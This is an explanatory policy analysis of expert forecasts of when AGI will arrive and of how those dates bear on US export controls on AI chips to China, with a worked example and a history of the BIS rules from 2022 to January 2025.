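The shorter timelines soon reached military readers. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published in Defense One on 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This describes an early possibility, but a hurried official could easily repeat it as a prediction. Politicians are already using the dates. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, after Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", Representative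 Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a ban and said that it "can't wait until 2027".

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

### Larger panels and later dates

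Surveys of broader groups of experts produce later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. Respondents gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked its expert panel in April and May 2026 when AGI would arrive. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in such tournaments. The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they considered 80% likely. They therefore saw roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the year by which they considered AGI 50% likely is later than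 2050.

In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

The IST paper describes its respondents' dates as close to those of the professional forecasting community. It cites the AI Futures Project and the Metaculus question on *weakly* general AI, whose date was about four years earlier than the respondents'. The harder Metaculus question is a much better match. The paper does not mention the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which put AGI some 18 years later, even though two of the paper's four authors work at that institute.

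| Source | When forecast | What is to arrive | Median | Spread or chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 | 80% of respondents' medians fall by 2035 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April–July 2026 | AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains | 2038 | Twenty respondents said never |
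| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | Late 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| Grace and colleagues | Late 2023 | Machines that can fully take over every occupation | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
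| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | – |
| Clark | May 2026 | An AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | During 2028 (implied) | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
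| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | – | About one in three within a year |

### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Grace and colleagues provide the best evidence that wording matters. They asked the same pool of researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* and when they would be able to take over every *occupation*. The two dates were 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. Wording alone can evidently shift an expert forecast by more than the gap between the security practitioners' forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's.

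The AI Futures Project's milestones are also easier to reach than they sound. Its Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. That could happen while human researchers were still very useful, as long as the company would lose more by giving up its AI. The project's earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, applies the same test to software engineers. Neither system would have to be good at diplomacy or intelligence analysis, so both could arrive well before AGI in IST's sense.

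The difference between a superhuman AI researcher and AGI hardly matters in practice to many of these forecasters, because they expect such a researcher to develop AGI quickly. Someone who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion could accept the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

Definitions can't explain all the differences between these forecasts. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved by about three years in a single autumn, and Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with him about that milestone while using his definition of it. The practitioners' definition requires human-level ability in *all* domains, which is hardly narrower than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The institute does set a higher standard in each occupation, which probably explains some of the 18-year gap. The rest looks like real disagreement between the two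 groups about how fast AI is progressing.

### Which forecasts have proved wrong?

Many recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Superforecasters once gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* This is an advocacy page, so its example is naturally a striking miss, but larger surveys have also moved toward earlier dates. When Grace and her colleagues asked in 2022 when machines would be able to do every task, the median answer was 2060. A year later, it was 2047.

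Specialists who follow AI daily have also been surprised by its pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate implies a considerably larger speedup. Kokotajlo, whose published timelines were among the shortest, had given only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did.

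An older survey of AI experts has a more balanced record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared its forecasts with what had happened since and found that the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and that most of the errors were small. The result is respectable, but the milestones were narrow, such as winning at poker. Nobody can yet grade a forecast of AGI itself, unless one accepts the claim that AGI has already arrived.

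*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, named 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, though some of its authors expected it later. By the end of the year, the project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model, largely because the project now expected less help from AI before that point. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, as saying that many others were also pushing their dates back as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were.

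Forecasts then began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the group calculated that AI's speedup of Anthropic's research was about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The scenario, which had looked too fast in January, now looked too slow. The November finding covers only one quantity at one company and depends on a heavily redacted report, so it may not last either.

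### What forecasters stand to gain

Some forecasters benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon. AI companies need investors to believe that very valuable systems are close. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. This statement promotes the company, but a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so the forecast deserves more weight than a claim made on a podcast. The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause or slow down, and a date of 2027 makes its case urgent. But it published longer timelines in December 2025, even though they weakened that case, which makes its forecasts more credible.

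Late or indefinite dates can also serve the interests of the people who give them. Sacks, a longtime venture capitalist, served an administration that wanted lighter regulation, and imminent AGI would be an argument for heavier rules. Christiano's interests are mixed, since he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also asks OpenAI, among others, to pause some of its research.

The practitioners in the IST survey have less at stake in whether AGI arrives by any particular year, but they depend on information from people with more at stake. Many of them complained that the government lacks the expertise to test companies' claims itself. IST interprets the overlap between practitioners' and forecasters' dates as a sign that very different groups can see the same leap in capability, but the dates may equally overlap because the practitioners have been reading the forecasts.

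## How does the expected date change which policy is best?

An expected date for AGI changes a decision only when one policy works better if AGI comes early and another works better if it comes late. Controls on advanced chips are the clearest example. A country that can't buy the best chips will train and run less AI this year, but it also has a stronger reason to make its own chips. If AGI arrives while China still depends on foreign chips, the controls will have held China back when it mattered most. But if China has built its own chip industry by then, US companies may have lost a huge market for very little benefit.

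*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, by the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, describes the dispute as one about two dates: when AI will transform economies and armed forces, and when China will be able to make competitive chips. AGI in 2035 would be early if China needed until 2040 to catch up in chipmaking, and late if it needed only until 2030.

### The case for controls

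In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of only $5–6 million. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value. Many people concluded that US export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the controls now mattered more than ever.

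Amodei saw no reason to expect that cheaper training would reduce anyone's need for chips. Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability, by about fourfold a year, he estimated, but developers spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model. He thought DeepSeek's costs roughly fit this trend, for a model close in ability to US models that were seven to ten months older.

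Amodei then predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several US companies would have the chips. If China had them too, it might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would be alone in having such AI, at least for a time, and might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

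DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, some of them probably smuggled. This did not change Amodei's mind about export controls, because he thought a country could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

The argument for export controls depends heavily on the date. Amodei called well-enforced controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips, which leaves out the chips China might make itself. That omission hardly matters if the decisive year is 2027, but it would be the argument's biggest weakness if the decisive year were 2035. His company, Anthropic, still expected transformative AI by 2028 in a later post, *2028 AI leadership*, which called the controls "incredibly successful".

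In *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. Another replied that the thieves probably wouldn't have enough computing power to compete. This is a good reply, because even if theft wiped out a lead in model quality, a country with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

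### The case for selling chips

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes the opposite case most plainly. It accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been imminent and only US chips could produce it, because a delay of a few years would have let US companies get there first. Without that prospect, it argues, strict controls shut US suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese chipmakers.

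The commentary also claimed that AI progress had stalled. That now looks wrong, because METR's November report found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving almost twice as fast as before. The conditional argument still holds for anyone who expects AGI in the 2040s. ICLE quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that the restrictions would make China win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term".

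Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, would sell China the chips for a different reason. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, manufacture Chinese designs too. A war over Taiwan would probably destroy TSMC's factories, so China has a reason not to attack the island as long as it needs them, and export controls weaken that reason.

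Thompson's argument also shows how a short timeline can count against controls. China has been able to wait because its position relative to Taiwan improves every year. If its leaders expect the United States to have militarily important AI soon, built on Taiwanese chips that China can't buy, they have a reason to attack sooner. Thompson didn't estimate how likely this is, but even a slightly higher risk of war would be a lot to accept for a lead of several months.

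### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose tight controls would give the United States an 18-month lead over China if AGI arrives within six years. If AGI arrives later, China's new chip industry would cut that lead to three months. Open sales would keep China dependent on US chips and give the United States an eight-month lead whenever AGI arrives.

Let P be the probability that AGI arrives within six years. The expected lead under tight controls, in months, is

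18P + 3(1 − P) = 3 + 15P.

Tight controls give a longer expected lead than the eight months from open sales when the probability P is greater than one third. An official who puts P at 50% expects a lead of 10.5 months from tight controls and should choose them. A colleague who puts it at 20% expects only six months from tight controls and should choose open sales. They should choose different policies even if they agree completely about China, chips and the value of a lead.

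This calculation needs more than a median date. The invented forecasters A and B from earlier both had a median of 2035, but A gave a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and a 40% chance between 2030 and 2035. If that 40% is spread evenly, A gives a 30% chance by the end of 2032, six years from now. A therefore expects a lead of 7.5 months from tight controls and prefers open sales by only half a month. B gives less than a 10% chance by the end of 2032, so B expects a lead of less than 4.5 months from tight controls and prefers open sales by a wide margin.

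The calculation also assumes that every month of lead is equally valuable. Suppose instead that a lead is useful only if it lasts at least 12 months, perhaps because AI needs that long to speed up its own development. Only tight controls could produce such a lead, with probability P, so they would be better even if P were 5%. If instead the United States needs just six months to test its AGI before China catches up, and a longer lead adds nothing, open sales would always provide enough time. They would then be better unless AGI were certain to arrive within six years. Officials who argue about dates may actually disagree about why they want a lead.

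### Changing the assumptions

The threshold for P is the lead under open sales minus the late lead under tight controls, divided by the early lead under tight controls minus the late one. The leads in this table are also invented.

| Assumption | Early lead, tight controls | Late lead, tight controls | Lead, open sales | Tight controls give the larger expected lead if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 months | 3 months | 8 months | P is above 33% |
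| Controls speed up Chinese chipmaking only a little | 18 months | 6 months | 8 months | P is above 17% |
| Controls don't speed it up at all | 18 months | 18 months | 8 months | Always |
| Smuggling weakens the controls | 10 months | 3 months | 8 months | P is above 71% |

In the third row, the date of AGI no longer affects which policy is best. The whole case for waiting to see how fast AI develops therefore depends on how much the controls help Chinese chipmakers.

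The evidence is mixed on whether US restrictions spurred China's effort to make its own advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was already selling chips made with a fairly advanced "7-nanometre" process by July 2022, according to the analyst Gregory Allen, whom ICLE quotes. The Biden administration's main controls came three months later, so they can't have started the effort, but earlier US measures may have helped to start it. Thompson had warned in 2018 that restrictions on the Chinese company ZTE would spur China to invest in chips.

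The controls have also made that investment less productive. Allen reports that SMIC makes only tens of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. But Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* suggests that China could get around the controls entirely within five years. It reports that China imported $30.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, apparently to stockpile it, and that Chinese toolmakers such as Naura are taking business from US ones.

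Considering chips and chipmaking machines separately helps make sense of both sides' evidence. A ban on chips gives Chinese buyers a reason to support Chinese suppliers, while a ban on machines makes it harder for those suppliers to make good chips. Thompson wants to end the chip ban and tighten the machine ban. A government that enforced both might get the early lead without losing most of it later, but Thompson acknowledges that a ban on machines could also lead China to develop its own.

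Controls could also backfire in another way. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity might be speeding up China's AI progress by teaching its engineers to do more with less. DeepSeek, for example, devoted 20 of the 132 processing units on each of its chips to managing communication with other chips, which helped it get around a limit Nvidia had built in to comply with US rules. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so US companies can use them on far more chips. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his problem is the ban on advanced chips and has never been money.

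The six-year turning point is itself a guess. If China needs ten years to build a competitive chip industry, P becomes the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, which is about 51% for forecaster A and 63% for B. Both should then switch to tight controls, even though their AGI forecasts haven't changed.

Early AGI doesn't always justify controls, either. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, describes eight possible worlds. Each is a different combination of answers to three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the best models. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence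 is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing. If copying is easy because China has good chips of its own, they consider chip controls essentially useless, even if superintelligence is achievable. If copying is easy because China steals models or trains its own to imitate them, controls can still gain time.

### Budgets and weapons

The same reasoning applies to anything slow to deliver. Pentagon officials begin work on a budget about two years before they can spend it, and a major weapon often takes more than ten years to enter service. If AGI arrives in 2028, the armed forces will have to respond largely with money officials are already requesting.

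Forecaster A gives less than a 10% chance that AGI will arrive before money requested today becomes available at the end of 2028. For a weapon begun today that enters service at the end of 2036, A puts the chance that AGI will come first at about 51%, and Forecaster B puts it at 63%. Many weapons would still be useful after AGI, but one whose value depends on staying hidden from enemy sensors might not be. A planner who accepts either forecast has good reason to prefer designs that engineers can change late and to order in small batches.

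Certification can take too long even when the money is available. The US military can take over a year to approve an AI vendor and its model, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, then after a year of certification, the newest models will handle tasks eight times as long as the approved model can. Faster certification would help even if AGI were decades away.

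A short timeline can also make a slow policy pointless. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that it is already too late for such policy if AGI is near, and that if AGI is far off, the winner will be whichever country benefits most from AI. Commenters pointed out that export controls work faster than new factories, and the author conceded that the controls would probably matter. A factory that opens in 2031 won't matter to someone who expects AGI in 2028, but it should probably matter more than this year's chip sales to someone who expects AGI in 2040.

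### Two wrong forecasts from the nuclear age

US intelligence agencies have misjudged a rival's progress in both directions. In the late 1940s the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. That range was too narrow, because Soviet scientists tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, the CIA was still circulating the same dates while analysts finished interpreting the fallout that US aircraft had collected. President Truman announced the Soviet test in September and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, so he had about four months to make a major decision.

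The "missile gap" was an error in the other direction. In 1958 US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number seems to have been four. The United States had been ahead, but its missile programme kept growing. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the country would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

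In the invented chip example, too, both kinds of error shorten the expected lead. If officials think P is 60% and choose tight controls, but the evidence supports only 10%, they get an expected lead of 4.5 months instead of eight, a loss of 3.5 months. If they think P is 10% and choose open sales, but the evidence supports 60%, they get eight months instead of 12, a loss of four months. With these numbers, assuming that AGI will come early isn't automatically the safer choice.

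The nuclear cases are an imperfect guide to AI. Aircraft can detect a nuclear test from thousands of miles away, and satellites can count missile launchers. Neither method can show what an AI model is able to do, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AI might last much longer.

### What if no single moment decides the contest?

The worked example counts the lead only on the day AGI arrives. Critics of the race to AGI say there is no such day. The Cipher Brief's article describes AI as a continuous technology with "no single threshold" that gives anyone a decisive advantage. It also says the US lead over China has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite the controls. Like Mitre, it argues that adoption may matter more to the armed forces than having the best model. The Federation of American Scientists likewise concluded from its 2025 forum that the dangers grow gradually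 as AI gets better at reasoning and acting alone.

The model also works for a contest without a threshold. A planner can measure the lead every year, rather than on one day, and weight each year by how much AI matters in it. Timing still matters, but the planner no longer has to predict when AGI will arrive. P is then the share of the total weight that falls in the first six years, and tight controls still give the larger average lead when P is more than one third. If every year counts equally, tight controls are better for a planner who looks less than 18 years ahead, and open sales are better over a longer period.

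A harder problem for the model is that leads may be worth little. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) points out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears so quickly. However, a gap in test scores doesn't show how many months apart the two countries are, and two models can score almost the same on a test that is too easy for both. If copying is that fast, the 18-month lead in the worked example is unrealistic, and chip controls would need another justification, such as limiting how much AI China can run.

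This objection is weakest if an intelligence explosion occurs, since that could turn even a three-month lead into a very large one. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether to expect an intelligence explosion.

### Measures that pay off at any date

Independent testing of AI models is a "no-regrets" measure, meaning that it is worth doing whatever the date of AGI. Testing may provide a warning if AGI is two years away, and it will still find models that help hackers if AGI never comes. The Federation of American Scientists also lists war games, a coordination centre for AI risks modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, and consultation with allies before the government restricts supply chains it shares with them.

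No measure is entirely free of regrets, since even a small office takes skilled people away from other work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, prefer the term "low-regret". To qualify, a measure must cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research. It must also target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and create no regulator that others could easily misuse. The paper calls for AI companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, and for Congress to require reports of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

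They also include measures to extend the US lead over China, which are harder to call low-regret. In the worked example, tight chip controls shorten the US lead by five months if AGI comes late. Tighter limits on chipmaking machines are closer to low-regret, since even Thompson, who would end the chip ban, supports them.

Officials still have to decide on chip sales, and they can't do so without some view of the date. Sullivan and Feldman advise them to choose the future they think most likely, test each policy against it and against the most dangerous alternatives, and ask which policies they could reverse. Neither selling chips nor restricting them is fully reversible, because the United States can't recall chips it has already sold, and a Chinese factory built because of the controls will keep running after they end. A one-year export licence for a limited number of chips at least reduces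 the size of any mistake.

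## Did expectations of AGI lead to the chip controls of 2022 to January 2025?

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. Expecting AGI soon would be a good reason for these controls, but the Bureau of Industry and Security cited Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance instead. Expectations about AI influenced the rules, and more strongly over time. But what officials wrote then shows only that they expected models to keep getting more capable, not that they expected AGI by a particular year.

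### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) made exporters apply for a licence before sending an advanced AI chip, or a computer containing one, to China. BIS would review most applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant gave a strong reason to approve. The requirement applied to every buyer in China, including ordinary companies and universities.

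BIS required a licence for a chip only if it scored 4,800 or more on a measure of processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second threshold matters for AI because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly send one another results.

BIS also had to control chips made abroad, since TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan. It used a "foreign direct product" rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made chip if it was made with certain US technology or software, or in a factory built with them. Other parts of the October rule restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China.

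### How to score a chip

In 2023 BIS named its measure Total Processing Performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation.

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score at either length. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Exporters must use the highest score the chip could theoretically reach. They leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which manufacturers often include in their advertising.

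Nvidia's 16-bit speeds, without that extra, give these scores:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 104% |
| H100 | about 989 | about 15,824 | 330% |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49% |

### Two rounds of tightening

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market that exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 kept the H100's processing speed for AI work, which was more than three times the rule's threshold. Chinese companies could still buy it legally because the rule covered only chips that also exchanged data faster than the H800 did.

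In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the communication-speed test, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) controlled any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however slowly it communicates. BIS also began measuring performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, so that buyers could not combine many small chips, each below the threshold, into something just as powerful. A chip with a TPP of as little as 1,600 now fell into the strictest category if its density was 5.92 or more.

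BIS added a lower category for weaker data-centre chips, which exporters could in some cases send to China after notifying BIS. A chip fell into this category if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to meet neither condition. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, below 3.2, if its silicon has the same area as the H100's (814 square millimetres).

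The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. BIS would normally approve those sales, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

In December 2024 BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and on more chipmaking equipment. TPP doesn't measure memory. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so the H20 is better at running trained models than one would expect from its TPP score.

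### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, BIS extended the controls to the whole world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights.

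BIS divided the world into three groups:

- Buyers in 18 close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could import chips without individual licences if their headquarters were also in an allied country or the United States.
- Most other countries received a quota of about 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s. Data-centre companies that met security standards could apply to import more.
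- China and other countries under US arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) made an exception for small orders, allowing each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

The controls on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that, so BIS had set the threshold mostly for future models.

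Exporters would have had to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule from 15 May 2025, but by then BIS had announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### What officials said at the time

When BIS explained the first rule in October 2022, it said China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve electronic warfare, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. BIS wrote of "immediate concerns". The only date it gave for AI was 2030, the year by which China had announced that it intended to lead the world in the field.

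The policy had also been developing for years. The rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on its list of restricted buyers between 2015 and 2021. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers it believed were used in nuclear weapons work, when very few people in Washington were thinking about AGI.

BIS later explained that it acted quickly in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. That reason would have applied no matter when officials expected AGI, so their hurry does not show that they expected it soon.

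The formula suggests that AI mattered more to BIS than its long passages on nuclear weapons imply. Scientists normally simulate nuclear explosions with 64-bit numbers. On 64-bit operations alone, the A100 would score about 1,250 and the H100 about 4,300, both below the threshold of 4,800. They exceed it only on operations with the shorter numbers used in AI, and BIS dealt with supercomputers in a separate part of the rule. BIS was therefore targeting AI chips specifically, though it could have wanted to keep them from the Chinese armed forces without believing that AGI was possible.

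Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, gave the most ambitious statement of the policy three weeks before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". When asked about the administration's technology strategy a week before the rule, the White House official Tarun Chhabra referred his audience to this speech, according to a Brookings transcript (2022).

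In his speech, Sullivan justified seeking the largest possible lead by calling computing a "force multiplier" for science, the economy and the armed forces. He said the same of biotechnology and clean energy, and he listed AI as one of several computing technologies, alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems. He also said the recent controls on Russia had shown that export restrictions could wear down an enemy's forces over time. The speech is consistent with a belief in AGI, since anyone who expected an intelligence explosion would also want the largest possible lead, but Sullivan did not state that belief.

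OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two months after the first rule, so the public excitement about AI that followed can't have led to the rule. An AGI motive is still possible, because researchers had published scaling laws in 2020 and a well-informed official could have drawn conclusions from them.

By October 2023 BIS was writing about "frontier" AI and large "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses. It said these models could help design weapons and improve military planning, and that it wanted to control chips useful for training them. Its examples were still military: automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons, and cyber attacks. BIS cited a February 2023 US intelligence assessment to explain China's ambitions. BIS did not claim a model would soon match people at most cognitive tasks.

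A forecast of AI progress is much clearer in documents from January 2025. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that performance "may continue" to improve as developers increase the scale and efficiency of their models. It added that, as models improved, they would make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and would support powerful cyber attacks. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official who oversaw BIS, said in a BIS statement that AI "will only grow more powerful". Biden had made a similar point in his memorandum three months earlier.

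### What officials have said since

The most important witness is Sullivan, who said in an interview after he left office, ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, that he had considered it his responsibility to play a central role in designing the China strategy. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the strategy as competing hard while managing the competition so that it didn't lead to conflict. He thought this approach could withstand "even the advent of very powerful artificial intelligence". He was clearly taking such AI seriously by then, and did so again in his 2026 article with Tal Feldman, but these remarks don't establish what he expected in September 2022.

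In a later essay for Foreign Affairs, Sullivan wrote that US policy had for decades assumed that China was only a few steps behind in the same race and that the American lead would last. If he already thought in 2022 that this assumption was wrong, he had reason enough to want a much larger lead, whether or not he expected AGI.

Ben Buchanan's account is better evidence of an AGI motive. He worked on technology policy in the Biden White House while BIS was writing these rules. In March 2025 he gave a short timeline for AGI, which he may already have held when the Diffusion Rule came out that January. It is much less safe to assume he held that view in 2022, since many people shortened their timelines after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Officials may also sincerely misremember how early they expected AGI, and they may benefit from appearing to have foreseen it.

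Outside commentators can credit the government with reasons it did not give in 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) says that the October 2022 controls directly targeted the computing infrastructure behind "frontier AI systems". That fairly describes what the controls did, but BIS did not use those words when it gave its reasons in 2022. Dario Amodei's argument for controls, published about two weeks after the Diffusion Rule, is evidence only of what an AI company's chief executive thought at the time.

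### Would the rules have existed without a belief in AGI?

The first rule would probably have been issued even without expectations of AGI. Its military reasons were sufficient on their own, Washington had been moving toward such controls since 2015, and Sullivan's new doctrine applied to chips in general. Some officials may also have had AGI in mind, and this may have made them willing to accept higher costs to US chipmakers, but no official text from the time confirms it.

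The Diffusion Rule is harder to explain without an expectation of rapid AI progress. BIS could justify quotas for friendly countries as a measure against smuggling, and it did say it wanted to counter "serious circumvention". But smuggling doesn't explain why BIS controlled the weights of models larger than almost any then in use. Officials must have expected developers to train such models soon, and the models to be dangerous in the wrong hands. Even so, someone who expected AI to become very useful for making biological weapons, but never to reach human level on all tasks, could have written the same rule.

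### Did the controls slow China?

The controls greatly reduced the computing power that Chinese companies could legally buy in a single chip. Before the October 2023 rule, Nvidia's best legal chip for China was the H800, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Afterwards it was the H20, with 2,368. A Chinese developer would have to buy, connect and power almost seven H20s to match the processing power of one H800. The gap is smaller when a company is running a finished model, because the H20 has fast memory.

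Chinese chipmakers couldn't easily fill the gap, since SMIC made far fewer advanced chips than it had planned. The restrictions on chipmaking machines probably caused much of this shortfall.

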